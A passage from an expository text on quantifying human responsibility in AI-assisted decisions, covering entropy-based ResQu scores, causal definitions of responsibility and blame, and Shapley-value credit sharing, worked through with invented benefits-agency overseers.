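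These figures assume that the operator and the designers weigh mistakes in the same way. If they disagree strongly, the operator should override more often, even when the classifier is much better at telling objects apart. Each party's decision criterion is the strength of evidence it requires before attacking, which depends on how serious it considers each of the two mistakes. When the classifier is three times as sensitive as the operator, her score rises from less than 10% to between 40% and 50% if one party's criterion is more than ten times the other's. An operator who is much more worried about civilian deaths than the designers were would reject many attacks that the classifier recommends. Her higher score would then reflect different values rather than better perception. The same could happen at the benefits agency if an overseer considered wrongful denials far worse than the AI's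 designers did.

A low score is therefore no criticism of the operator, because the model assumes that she does the best anyone could with her information. Douer and Meyer instead criticise policies that require a human in the loop regardless of what she can add. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, take an example from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which an operator in a closed room presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light goes on. Every shot needs her authorisation, but her score is 0. The designers could raise it by giving her some information of her own, provided she used it. Making the machine less capable would also raise her score, but would lead to more mistakes.

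The model gives a gate and a switch the same score if both make the same choices from the same information, but in practice their choices may differ. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports a detection experiment with 400 participants, some of whom received advice from an automated system while others supervised its decisions. The supervisors tended to contribute less to the outcome. Overseers' scores might therefore fall if an agency turned them from gates into switches, even if the AI and the claims stayed the same. Saad and Meyer adapted the model to allow for this effect, and the adapted model's predictions generally matched the participants' behavior.

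### Laboratory tests

The weapon example describes an ideal operator. To find out whether real people behave similarly, Douer and Meyer had 60 students act as factory quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether to accept or reject the item it represented. Forty percent of the items were defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. A red or green square showed whether an automatic classifier had labeled the item good or defective. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

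For half of the students, the experimenters made the lengths overlap so much that the students' own sensitivity was 1. The others had an easier task, with a sensitivity of 2.3. Each student worked with two classifiers, one with a sensitivity of 1, which was right about 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3, which was right about 87%. They did 100 trials with each classifier, the first 50 for practice.

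For example, an item that the better classifier marks red has an 82% chance of being defective, and one it marks green has a 9% chance. To maximise her points, one of the less accurate students should accept a red item only if it looks very short and reject a green one only if it looks very long. She would then accept about 1.9% of the red items and reject about 1.3% of the green ones. The conditional entropy would be about 0.116 bits and the total entropy about 0.983 bits, so her predicted score is 12%.

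A second experiment, with 30 students, examined what happens when the classifier's threshold doesn't suit the students' payoffs. All of these students had a sensitivity of 1, and both classifiers had a sensitivity of 2.3. One classifier used a threshold that suited the payoffs. The other gave a red signal at the slightest sign of a defect. It caught 99.6% of the defective items but also marked 65% of the good ones red, so a red signal was only weak evidence of a defect.

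| Students' sensitivity | Classifier's sensitivity | Classifier's threshold | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Suited to the payoffs | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | Suited to the payoffs | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | Suited to the payoffs | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | Suited to the payoffs | 47% | 60% |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3 | Suited to the payoffs | 12% | 43% |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3 | Far too ready to signal | 73% | 85% |

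Across these six conditions, the predicted and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98, so the model is good at predicting which arrangements will give people more influence. But correlation doesn't measure whether the values match, and the predictions range from 12% to 87% while the measured scores range only from 43% to 85%.

The largest gap was among the less accurate students with the better classifier, and it appeared in both experiments. These students relied too much on their own reading of the rectangles. An inspector using the average thresholds that Douer and Meyer report for them in the second experiment would override about one verdict in ten, as Ben and Cara do, and only about four in ten of those overrides would be right. In the first experiment, the students and the classifier together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the classifier alone had 2.3, so the students would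 have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Their score was almost four times the ideal one because they introduced errors. Harmful overrides can therefore raise the score in real data, as they do in Ben's invented case.

Douer and Meyer also asked the students how much they had relied on each classifier and whether they could have done as well without it. They used the answers to calculate how responsible the students felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the less accurate students averaged 4.3 with the worse classifier and 2.5 with the better one. Across the six conditions, felt and measured responsibility correlated at 0.94. A further analysis suggests that how responsible the students felt depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had contributed. The students judged another person in the same position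 much as they judged themselves. Most participants were engineering students, and they learned after every trial whether they had been right. An overseer at a benefits agency seldom finds out, so she might have a much poorer idea of both the AI's accuracy and her own.

### Stable behaviour and the choice of variables

To use the formula, an auditor has to estimate probabilities from records or derive them from what is known about the system. Douer and Meyer assume that the human and the machine together are stationary, meaning that these probabilities do not change over time, and ergodic, meaning that the probabilities can be estimated from a long enough record of one system. Learning, fatigue and software updates can all violate the assumption of stationarity.

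Suppose Cara had overridden no recommendations in the first half of the month and one in five in the second half. Her scores for the two halves would be 0 and 0.722, which average 0.361. An auditor who pooled the whole month would get 0.469, which is higher than that average and doesn't describe her work in either half. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation at different times to see whether the score stabilizes.

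Small samples can also give misleading scores. Someone who overrides 10% of recommendations in the long run has about a one-in-eight chance of overriding none of the next 20. If that happens, an auditor who checks only those 20 would give her a score of 0, the same as Ann's.

The auditor must also decide which AI variables to include, and this choice can change the result. Suppose the AI displays a confidence level with each recommendation, and an overseer reverses every recommendation with confidence below 60% and accepts the rest. If the log contains only the recommendations, she appears to make an independent contribution. If it also contains the confidence levels, we can predict all her decisions from the AI's output, and her score falls to 0.

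The full formula requires including everything the AI recorded about each claim, but hardly any two claims are alike in every detail. If we sort the decisions by all those details, most groups contain only one decision. We can't observe any uncertainty in a single decision, so every overseer would appear to be rubber-stamping the AI's output.

Even unlimited data would not solve this problem when the AI and the overseer read the same file. Suppose Cara always reaches the same decision on the same file. If the AI has recorded everything in the file, its data determine her decisions, and the full formula gives her a score of 0. Ben's random choices remain unpredictable, so his score stays at 0.469. The measure would then rank random overrides above skilled ones. Douer and Meyer avoid this result in the weapon example by assuming that the operator and the classifier observe different, uncorrelated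 properties. That assumption may be realistic for a camera and a radar, but it poorly describes an official and an AI reading the same documents.

The model is more reliable for comparing designs before anyone has used the system. A designer doesn't need exact probabilities to see that a person with no independent information will add almost nothing. Douer and Meyer recommend a sensitivity analysis, in which the designer varies the uncertain inputs and checks how much the score changes. In the weapon example, the designer often needs only a rough ratio of one party's sensitivity to the other's.

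### Decisions that unfold over time

Some decisions develop in stages, as when a radar operator revises her view of an approaching aircraft with each new reading. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) drop the assumption of stationarity for such cases. They build their model on causation strength, a measure of how strongly one factor influences another, and apply it to a choice between two categories. An automated system needs high sensitivity to have much influence on the human, but even a very sensitive system is unlikely to move a person with high sensitivity away from her original position.

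The balance between human and automation can change during a shift, because fatigue may reduce the human's sensitivity. Saad and Meyer describe a "Responsibility Cliff", since both the automation's influence and the human's causal responsibility are sensitive to such changes. The factory experiment's model is static, but it suggests how large the effect could be. With a classifier of sensitivity 2.3, the ideal score falls from 47% to 12% when the inspector's own sensitivity falls from 2.3 to 1. An ideal inspector would lose about three quarters of her influence while her duties stayed the same. The students' measured scores differed much less, at 60% and 46%, so a tired person may keep relying on her own judgement after it has stopped being useful.

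When a person makes up her mind also matters for measurement. *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made a series of linked decisions while observing a support system's output. They mostly settled on an answer in the first stage. They largely combined the evidence as they should, but they relied on their own impression of the system's accuracy, which was sometimes wrong. An auditor who compared only the last output with the last decision could easily mistake an opinion formed early on for a response to the AI's final advice.

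### Scores for a single past decision

An investigation usually concerns one event. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through unauthorised trading in London. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its internal risk and operations systems, and the chief executive and both heads of the equities business resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should have to resign whenever they ignore a warning that turns out to be right, since many warning systems produce mostly false alarms.

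The ResQu score can't answer this, because a single decision has no observable distribution from which to calculate an entropy. Douer and Meyer therefore propose two other measures for cases in which the human made the final choice. The first concerns the information behind the decision, and compares three estimates of how likely each possible state of the world was. One estimate uses only the AI's output, another uses only what the human observed for herself, and the third combines both in the best possible way. The human's share is:

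Share = D(combined, AI only) / [D(combined, AI only) + D(combined, human only)]

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two probability distributions. To calculate it, we average the two distributions, find how much information we would lose by using this average in place of each original, take the mean of the two losses, and take the square root of that mean. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. The human's share is therefore 0 if her own observations leave the AI's estimate unchanged, and 1 if the AI's output leaves her own estimate unchanged.

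Douer and Meyer give a worked example of an alert system, which we can picture as a fraud detector for transactions of which 20% are fraudulent. The system raises an alert, which alone would make the probability of fraud 72%. The employee's own observation alone would make it 1%, and the two together make it 8%. The combined estimate lies at a distance of 0.58 from the AI's and 0.16 from the employee's, so her share is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%. The system is generally more sensitive than she is, but she supplied most of the information here because her evidence was unusually strong. She dismisses the alert, and the transaction turns out to be fraudulent.

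The second measure concerns how reasonable her action was, given what she knew at the time. It compares the expected value of the action she chose with that of the best action available:

Reasonableness = e^(value of chosen action − value of best action)

In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, a false accusation loses 10 and a missed fraud loses 20. With an 8% probability of fraud, acting on the alert has an expected value of −8.4 and dismissing it has an expected value of 7.6. Dismissing the alert was therefore the best action and scores 100%, while acting on it would have scored almost 0, even though it would have caught the fraud. The measure keeps the employee from being judged in hindsight, which would help in a case like UBS. Douer and Meyer describe the inputs an investigator would need there, such as the warning system's false alarm rate and the employees' own ability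 to detect fraud, but they do not calculate a score.

As Douer and Meyer observe, the reasonableness score is nearly always close to 0 or 100%, because the exponential exaggerates differences in value. The score also depends on the units of the payoffs. If we divide every payoff in the example by 100, for instance by counting in hundreds of dollars instead of dollars, the gap between the two actions shrinks from 16 to 0.16, and the score for acting on the alert rises from practically 0 to 85%. Investigators would have to agree on a scale before they could compare two employees, and the formula doesn't specify one.

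Dan scores much higher on the information measure than on ResQu. Suppose that, for one denial he approved after reading the file, the AI's recommendation alone makes it 85% likely that denial is right, and the file alone does the same. Together they make it about 97% likely. This combined estimate is equally far from the two separate ones, so Dan's share is 50%, whereas his ResQu score for the month is 0. He gets credit for agreeing independently because the measure uses his evidence as well as his decision. The investigator would therefore have to reconstruct what he saw and how strongly it supported denial. She would also have to assume that he combined it correctly with the AI's output, since the measure describes an ideal reasoner with Dan's evidence. If she wrongly assumed that Ann had read the same file, she would give Ann 50% too.

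If the investigator knows that Ann read nothing, Ann's share of the information is 0. Her approval may still get the highest score for reasonableness. She knows that the AI is right 85% of the time, and if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, approving is the best action for someone who knows only that. The reasonableness score takes her information as given, so leaving the file unopened doesn't lower it, even if reading the file was her job.

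## Causal definitions of responsibility for a single decision

When the agency refuses a person's valid claim, she wants to know who caused that refusal. An entropy score describes a whole month of decisions, so it can't be used to determine who caused one of them. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed definitions of causation for single events, some of which produce a number. We can test them on one of the 75 valid claims that the AI recommended denying and Ann denied without opening the file.

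### The but-for test

Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Under this test, Ann's approval caused the denial, because the agency would have paid the claim if she had overridden the recommendation. The AI's recommendation also caused it, because Ann would have signed a recommendation to pay just as readily.

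The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the agency suspends a benefit whenever the AI or an officer flags it as suspect, and both flag the same one. If either had not flagged it, the other's flag would still have led to the suspension. Neither flag is a but-for cause, so the suspension appears to have no cause.

The but-for test has a similar problem when there is a backup. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, yet we want to call it a cause. If Ann denies a claim that her supervisor would have denied had she not, her decision also fails the test, even though the supervisor never touched the file.

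### Structural causal models and actual causes

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition that handles such cases. It relies on a structural causal model, which describes a situation with variables and equations that determine their values. For the denied claim, let R be 1 if the AI recommends denial, S be 1 if the overseer signs a denial, and D be 1 if the agency denies the claim. Ann signs whatever the AI recommends, so her equation is S = R. The agency denies the claim exactly when she signs a denial, so D = S. The contents of the claim, which are outside the model, determine R.

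To find what would have happened if Ann had signed a payment, we replace her equation with S = 0, leave R as it was, and recalculate D. D is then 0, so the agency would have paid. No variable may depend on itself, even through other variables, so that each such change has exactly one result.

An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
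2. Changing the event would have prevented the outcome, possibly while we hold some other variables at chosen values.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing is not a cause of a fire if dropping the cigarette would do.

The second condition is a but-for test under a special assumption. The definition has changed twice because the choice of assumptions is delicate. The original 2001 version lets us give other variables values they did not actually have, but adds a requirement meant to exclude bystanders such as Billy. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, describe a case that this version gets wrong. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not fire, and a third man shoots the prisoner with his own gun. The original definition counts loading the unused gun as a cause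 of the prisoner's death. A 2005 update fixed this by tightening that requirement.

Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler because it lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Likewise, the supervisor did not deny the claim, and if we hold that fact fixed, the outcome depends on Ann's signature.

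Under the modified definition, however, an overseer who merely copies the AI may not count as part of the cause. In the earlier example, both the AI and an officer flagged a benefit. If the officer judged the case herself, the two flags together are the cause, so hers is part of it even if she made the same mistake as the AI. If she copied the AI, neither flag would have appeared without the AI's, so the AI's flag is a sufficient explanation by itself and the third condition excludes hers as superfluous. Under the two earlier versions, her flag is a cause in both cases.

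*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) quotes a similar objection from the philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour. In their example, a gang joins its leader in a killing on his orders, and any one member's act would have been enough to kill the victim. The modified definition makes the leader the only cause, which they call "a morally intolerable result". Anyone using the definition to assess overseers should therefore check what it implies about people who only follow a machine.

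### Degrees of responsibility

All three versions treat causation as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn it into a matter of degree. They count the smallest number of other changes, k, that would make the outcome depend on a particular act, and define the degree of responsibility as:

Responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

An act that is not a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

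Ann's approval of the wrongful denial scores 1, and so does the AI's recommendation. The scores add up to 2, so they don't mean that each party was half responsible. They also don't conflict with Ann's ResQu score of 0, because ResQu measures what she added to the AI's output over the month, while the new score measures whether this denial depended on her signature.

If a panel decides by majority instead, each member's score depends on how the others voted:

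| Decision to deny | Other changes needed | Score of each person who approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ann signs alone | 0 | 1 |
| Panel approves 2–1 | 0 | 1 |
| Panel approves 3–0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Panel approves 9–0 | 4 | 1/5 |

An agency could therefore lower everyone's score by adding members to the panel, even if the new members don't read the file. On a panel of three, a member who votes against a wrongful denial and loses doubles each colleague's score from 1/2 to 1. If all the members copy the AI, its recommendation scores 1 whatever the size of the panel.

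The score also depends on details of the model, so two investigators could agree on every fact about a decision and still report different scores. Suzy scores 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, because her throw matters only once Billy's is removed. She scores 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit, unless we rule out as unrealistic the possibility that Billy throws and misses. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives an example in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter can split her votes, she could divide them equally and make the second voter decisive, so the second voter scores 1/2. If she can't split them, the second voter can never be decisive and scores 0.

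*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is responsible only if they could have taken some action that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. Ann is responsible because she could have prevented the denial by refusing to sign it. The AI is not responsible, because an overseer could have denied the claim even if the AI had recommended paying it. If a panel of three votes 3–0 for denial, nobody is responsible, since no single member could have guaranteed a different result.

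Douer and Meyer criticise the 1/(k + 1) score because it is deterministic and describes a known event, whereas a designer needs to know the human's average contribution over future events. They add that people and machines usually depend on each other's work and rarely act as complete substitutes. The first objection matters less to someone investigating a past denial. Researchers in explainable AI also apply the score to a classifier's inputs, as *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) describes. This doesn't require knowing how the classifier works internally. An investigator could use the score to find which entries in a claim led the AI to recommend denial.

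Its greater weakness for oversight is that it doesn't account for how carefully the overseer reviewed the claim. Suppose another overseer reads a valid claim thoroughly, but a mistaken letter from an employer makes it look invalid, and she approves the denial. Her approval was decisive, so she scores 1, the same as Ann. The AI's score may differ. If she would have denied the claim whatever the AI recommended, the recommendation made no difference and scores 0. To calculate the AI's score, an investigator would have to know how she would have responded to the opposite recommendation.

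### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes account of what the agent believed. We list the situations that she considered possible before acting, find her responsibility for the bad outcome in each, and average these values according to how likely she thought each situation was:

Blame = Σ (responsibility in a situation × probability of that situation)

They illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen who all fire. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

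Ann knows that 15% of the AI's recommended denials are wrong. If this claim is one of them, her signature is fully responsible for a wrongful denial. Otherwise, there is no wrongful denial. Her degree of blame is therefore 0.15. The careful overseer has read a file that seems to confirm the AI's recommendation. If she reasonably considers the denial 97% likely to be right, her degree of blame is 0.03.

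But a false belief can also reduce an overseer's blame. If Ann were convinced that the AI never erred, her degree of blame would be 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with a doctor who does not know that a drug is dangerous for patients with high blood pressure. He is blameless according to his own beliefs, but a lawyer might argue that he should have known about the danger and measured the patient's blood pressure. The formula works with either the beliefs he had or the beliefs he should have had, and it doesn't specify which to use.

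If we judge Ann by what she would have believed after reading the file, her degree of blame depends on what was in it. If the file had payslips that made the claim 90% likely to be valid, her blame would rise to 0.9. If she had received the file with the misleading letter, her blame would fall to 0.03, because reading it would not have helped. She breached her duty to read in both cases, so the degree of blame does not measure the breach.

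### Blameworthiness and the cost of acting otherwise

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask how much more likely the agent's action made the bad outcome than some alternative would have, and how costly that alternative was. For an action a and an alternative b, they define:

δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if b))

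Blameworthiness relative to b = δ × [N − max(0, cost of b − cost of a)] / N

The evaluator chooses N, which must be larger than the cost of any available action. A smaller N gives more weight to cost. The definition includes cost because we don't usually blame Bob for Tom's death if Bob could only have saved him by dying himself.

Suppose Ann could review claims as well as Cara, who leaves 35 wrongful denials among 500 recommended ones. Reading the file would then reduce the chance of a wrongful denial from 15% to 7%, so δ is 0.08. If a review takes 15 minutes and we set N at 60 minutes, her blameworthiness is 0.08 × 45/60, or 0.06. If N is 20 minutes, it is 0.02. The formula rightly reduces the blame on an overseer whose employer has made proper review very burdensome for her, but it gives no rule for choosing N.

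Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner then take the highest value over all the alternatives. Ann could have reversed the recommendation without reading anything, which would have taken no extra effort and made a wrongful denial impossible, so her blameworthiness rises to 0.15. This compares her with someone who pays every claim, valid or not, because the formula is applied to one bad outcome at a time. To get a sensible answer, an evaluator would have to exclude such alternatives or count wrongful payments as part of their cost.

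Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner are clearer about beliefs, and say that the agent's own probabilities may be the wrong ones to use. A drunk driver may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may not know about a warning because he was too lazy to read it. In such cases they would use the probabilities the person should have had. By that standard, Ann couldn't excuse herself by believing the AI was infallible.

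Groups create a further difficulty because a group can be highly blameworthy even when each member bears little or no blame. When too many fishermen overfish and the stock collapses, each can say that his own restraint would have made little difference, given what he expected of the others. Similarly, a panel member who is certain that her two colleagues will approve a denial has a blameworthiness of 0, because her vote can't change the result. If her colleagues are equally certain, their blameworthiness is also 0. Yet the panel as a single agent could have prevented the denial, so it is highly blameworthy. That blame then has to be divided among the members, and later researchers have used the Shapley value to do this.

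### Errors that the AI flags and errors it does not

The same comparison works for an organisation's decision to use AI. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) studies systems in which the AI decides alone when it is confident and flags uncertain cases for a human. It compares this arrangement with having a human decide every case. The arrangement's blameworthiness is the increase in the probability of a wrong decision, discounted for any savings.

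For individual errors, they ask whether the human would have made the same mistake without the AI. If so, they call the error inevitable, and otherwise avoidable. They then assign responsibility by these rules:

| Type of error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the AI flagged the case | The human who decided |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not flag the case | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
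| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |

Qi and colleagues tested the framework on chest X-rays, with a weaker image classifier as the AI and a stronger one, ResNet-18, in place of the doctor. The combined system made 158 errors. Two were inevitable and flagged, 83 were inevitable and unflagged, and 73 were avoidable. The stand-in doctor was therefore responsible for only two errors, although it would have made 85 of them by itself. The F1-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure of accuracy, was 0.896 for the stand-in doctor alone and 0.831 for the combined system.

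In a second test, GPT-4 replaced one of two human essay graders. Qi and colleagues reported a blameworthiness of 0.522, which is 1 minus the system's agreement with the correct grades (0.478). This compares the system with perfect grading, but their definition calls for a comparison with human graders, who also make mistakes.

The rules protect the human from blame for cases she never saw, which is reasonable. The rule for inevitable errors that the AI flagged is harder to justify. Qi and colleagues describe inevitable errors as beyond the abilities of both the human and the AI, yet they hold the human responsible for one if the AI asked for her help. Under this rule, a doctor who misses a disease that nobody could have seen on a flagged scan is responsible, whether she examined the scan as well as anyone could or barely looked at it.

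The rules give worse results at the benefits agency. Every claim goes to an overseer, so we can treat every claim as flagged. Ann signs all 150 of the AI's errors. If her own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she would have decided 30 of those claims wrongly and 120 correctly without the AI. The rules make her responsible for the 30 she would have got wrong anyway. They make the AI and its designers responsible for the other 120, which she could have prevented by reading the files.

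The rules fail here because they omit errors that are both flagged and avoidable. Qi and colleagues assume that an avoidable error would not have happened if the AI had asked for help. That held in their X-ray test, where the stand-in doctor judged only the image. But real overseers also see the AI's opinion, and in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, some physicians abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. In their conclusion, Qi and colleagues instead divide avoidable errors into flagged and unflagged ones and allow that the human may be responsible for some. That version would fit Ann's case better. A fair rule would also need to depend on whether a careful review would have caught the error, given the time and information the overseer had.

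### The difficulty of computing causes

We can work out causes by hand for one claim and one overseer, but the work grows quickly as we add variables, because we may have to try many combinations of changes. Computer scientists group problems by difficulty into complexity classes. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. NP-complete problems are among the hardest in NP, and no known method solves every case of one quickly.

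Under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, deciding whether one event caused another is NP-complete if every variable has two possible values. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues explain that with more values, it is complete for a harder class, Σ₂ᴾ. They prove that the 2005 update made the problem harder still, complete for a class they call D₂ᴾ. Halpern's 2015 modification reduced the complexity to D₁ᴾ, a class of problems that each combine a search with a proof that another search must fail. Here, the search is for a change that would have prevented the outcome, and the proof shows that no smaller change would have prevented it.

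Computing the degree of responsibility also requires finding the smallest k. A computer can do this by binary search, asking at each step whether k is below some value. With two-valued variables, the problem is complete for FP^NP[log n], which means that the number of such questions to an NP solver grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. With more values, each question needs a Σ₂ᴾ solver. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* identifies special cases that are easy enough for practical use.

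These classes describe the worst case, but even recent software can handle only small problems. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method that provably finds every actual cause of an event, using the 2015 definition. The method works backwards from the outcome that did not happen to the combinations of values that could have produced it. On a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, it solved all 390 test problems with up to 15 variables but ran out of memory at 16 variables. Each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations, so doubling the memory allows roughly one more variable. The method also needs a complete set of equations, including one for the overseer.

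### Long sequences of actions

When a person supervises an AI agent through dozens of steps, an investigator needs a model of each action and of what each party knew at the time. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) builds such models for several agents who each see only part of the situation.

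Existing definitions of causation can give strange answers when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because he has seen this. The Halpern–Pearl definitions count the antidote as a cause of the man's survival because the poison would have killed him without it, even though there would have been no poison without the antidote. The same mistake could occur in a safety test if a tester inserts a dangerous command only when she knows that an overseer is watching. The definitions would credit the overseer with preventing a danger that existed only because he was watching.

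Halpern handles the coffee example by excluding abnormal possibilities, but Triantafyllou and colleagues construct other sequences in which that does not help. They add a condition that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when taking it in the imagined sequence. For example, an overseer who approved the seventh step after seeing the first six would have had different information if the third had been different. In simulations of a card game with 12 actions, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition violated this condition for at least two actions in most games. Correcting this and a related fault changed the players' responsibility scores by a combined total of up to 50% under one scoring method and up to 112% under another.

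Checking every combination of actions soon becomes impractical. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) therefore uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The program changes a few actions, replays the sequence to see whether the outcome changes, and spends more time on the kinds of change that have already led it to find causes. It also skips combinations that could not affect the scores.

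Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the program on three team card games. In a ten-card version of Euchre, it needed at most 420,000 steps of play to find the exact scores, while an exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion. For ten-card Spades, the figures were 350,000 and 6.2 billion. They could not compute exact scores for the largest games, so they compared the program's results with known minimum scores. The program reached these minimums in 96% of runs in one game and in every run in the others. The search changed at most four actions at a time, so it could miss a failure that depended on more than four approvals.

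These results assume that the investigator knows all the chance events behind the sequence, such as how a player would have chosen at random in a different position. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic withheld this information, the program had to average over ten plausible versions of those events. In more than 75% of runs, it estimated every player's score to within 0.25. That margin is large, since the scores for deciding alone and for sitting on a unanimous panel of three differ by only 0.5. More computing time would not remove the error, because the record of a game may be consistent with many versions of the chance events.

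*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends counterfactual responsibility to agents who plan under uncertainty, such as vehicles that must weigh travel time against a penalty for responsibility in a collision. But a better definition can't establish what an agent would have done. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that two causal models can predict the same observed behaviour equally well but predict different outcomes for a particular counterfactual. Engineers who save an AI agent's state and random seeds may be able to rerun its part of the sequence with a different approval, but the investigator still has to assume how the overseer would have responded, because her part can't be rerun.

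## Dividing credit and blame with Shapley values

To divide a panel's blame for a wrongful denial among its members, we need a rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. Cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of what groups can achieve together, offers several such rules. The best known is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It can divide credit as well as blame, so an agency could use it to calculate what percentage of its good decisions to attribute to the overseer and what percentage to the AI.

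### The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index

A cooperative game has a set of players and a number, v, for how well each possible group of them would do, including the empty group. At the benefits agency, v could be the share of claims that the group would decide correctly.

Suppose the players join one at a time in a random order. As each one joins, v rises or falls. A player's Shapley value is the average of these changes over every possible order:

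Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of players, S runs over all groups that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S have joined before i.

A human and an AI can join in only two orders, so the formula becomes:

Human's value = ½ × [v(human) − v(nobody)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(AI)]

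The first bracket is what the human would achieve without the AI. The second is her marginal contribution, which is what she adds when the AI is already deciding.

The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, uses the same changes but gives every group S the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. It equals the Shapley value when there are two players, but with three or more it can differ, and the players' values may not add up to the joint result.

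### The shares of the four overseers

Ann, Ben and Cara would each decide 80% of claims correctly alone, and the AI 85%. Suppose that when the group is empty, the agency tosses a coin and gets 50% right.

| Overseer | v(both) | Overseer's Shapley value | AI's Shapley value | Overseer's share of the joint gain | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.85 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 43% | 0 points |
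| Ben | 0.78 | 0.115 | 0.165 | 41% | −7 points |
| Cara | 0.91 | 0.180 | 0.230 | 44% | +6 points |

Ann's Shapley value is ½ × (0.80 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.85 − 0.85) = 0.15. She and the AI together improve on the coin by 0.35, so her share is 0.15/0.35, or 43%.

Ann gets this share without reading a file because the Shapley value credits her with the 300 extra claims she could have decided correctly on her own. All three overseers have this ability, so the first half of the formula gives each of them 0.15. Only the second half depends on what they did with the AI's recommendations, and it moves their shares by at most a few percentage points. Cara decided 130 more claims correctly than Ben, but her share is only three points higher.

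Dan's share depends on how accurately he would decide claims without the AI, which his month's work doesn't reveal. The AI made no errors, so v(AI) and v(both) are both 1. If Dan alone would decide 80% of claims correctly, his share is 30%, and if he would decide all of them correctly, it is 50%. Ann would also have received 30% in that month. The formula can therefore distinguish her from Dan only by their skill without the AI, not by whether they read the files.

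These percentages are also poor measures of blame. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin object that the Shapley value can assign more blame to those who contribute more to a task. If the agency used the table to divide blame for its remaining errors, Cara would likewise bear a larger share than Ann. The problem would be the agency's choice of game, which divides the gain in accuracy rather than the remaining errors.

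### The choice of baseline

The coin toss was an assumption. With nobody to decide, the agency might issue no decisions at all, or it might go back to an older program that decides 75% of claims correctly. Each possibility gives different shares:

| With nobody deciding | v(nobody) | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency issues no decisions | 0 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| The agency tosses a coin | 0.50 | 43% | 41% | 44% |
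| The agency uses an older program | 0.75 | 25% | −33% | 34% |

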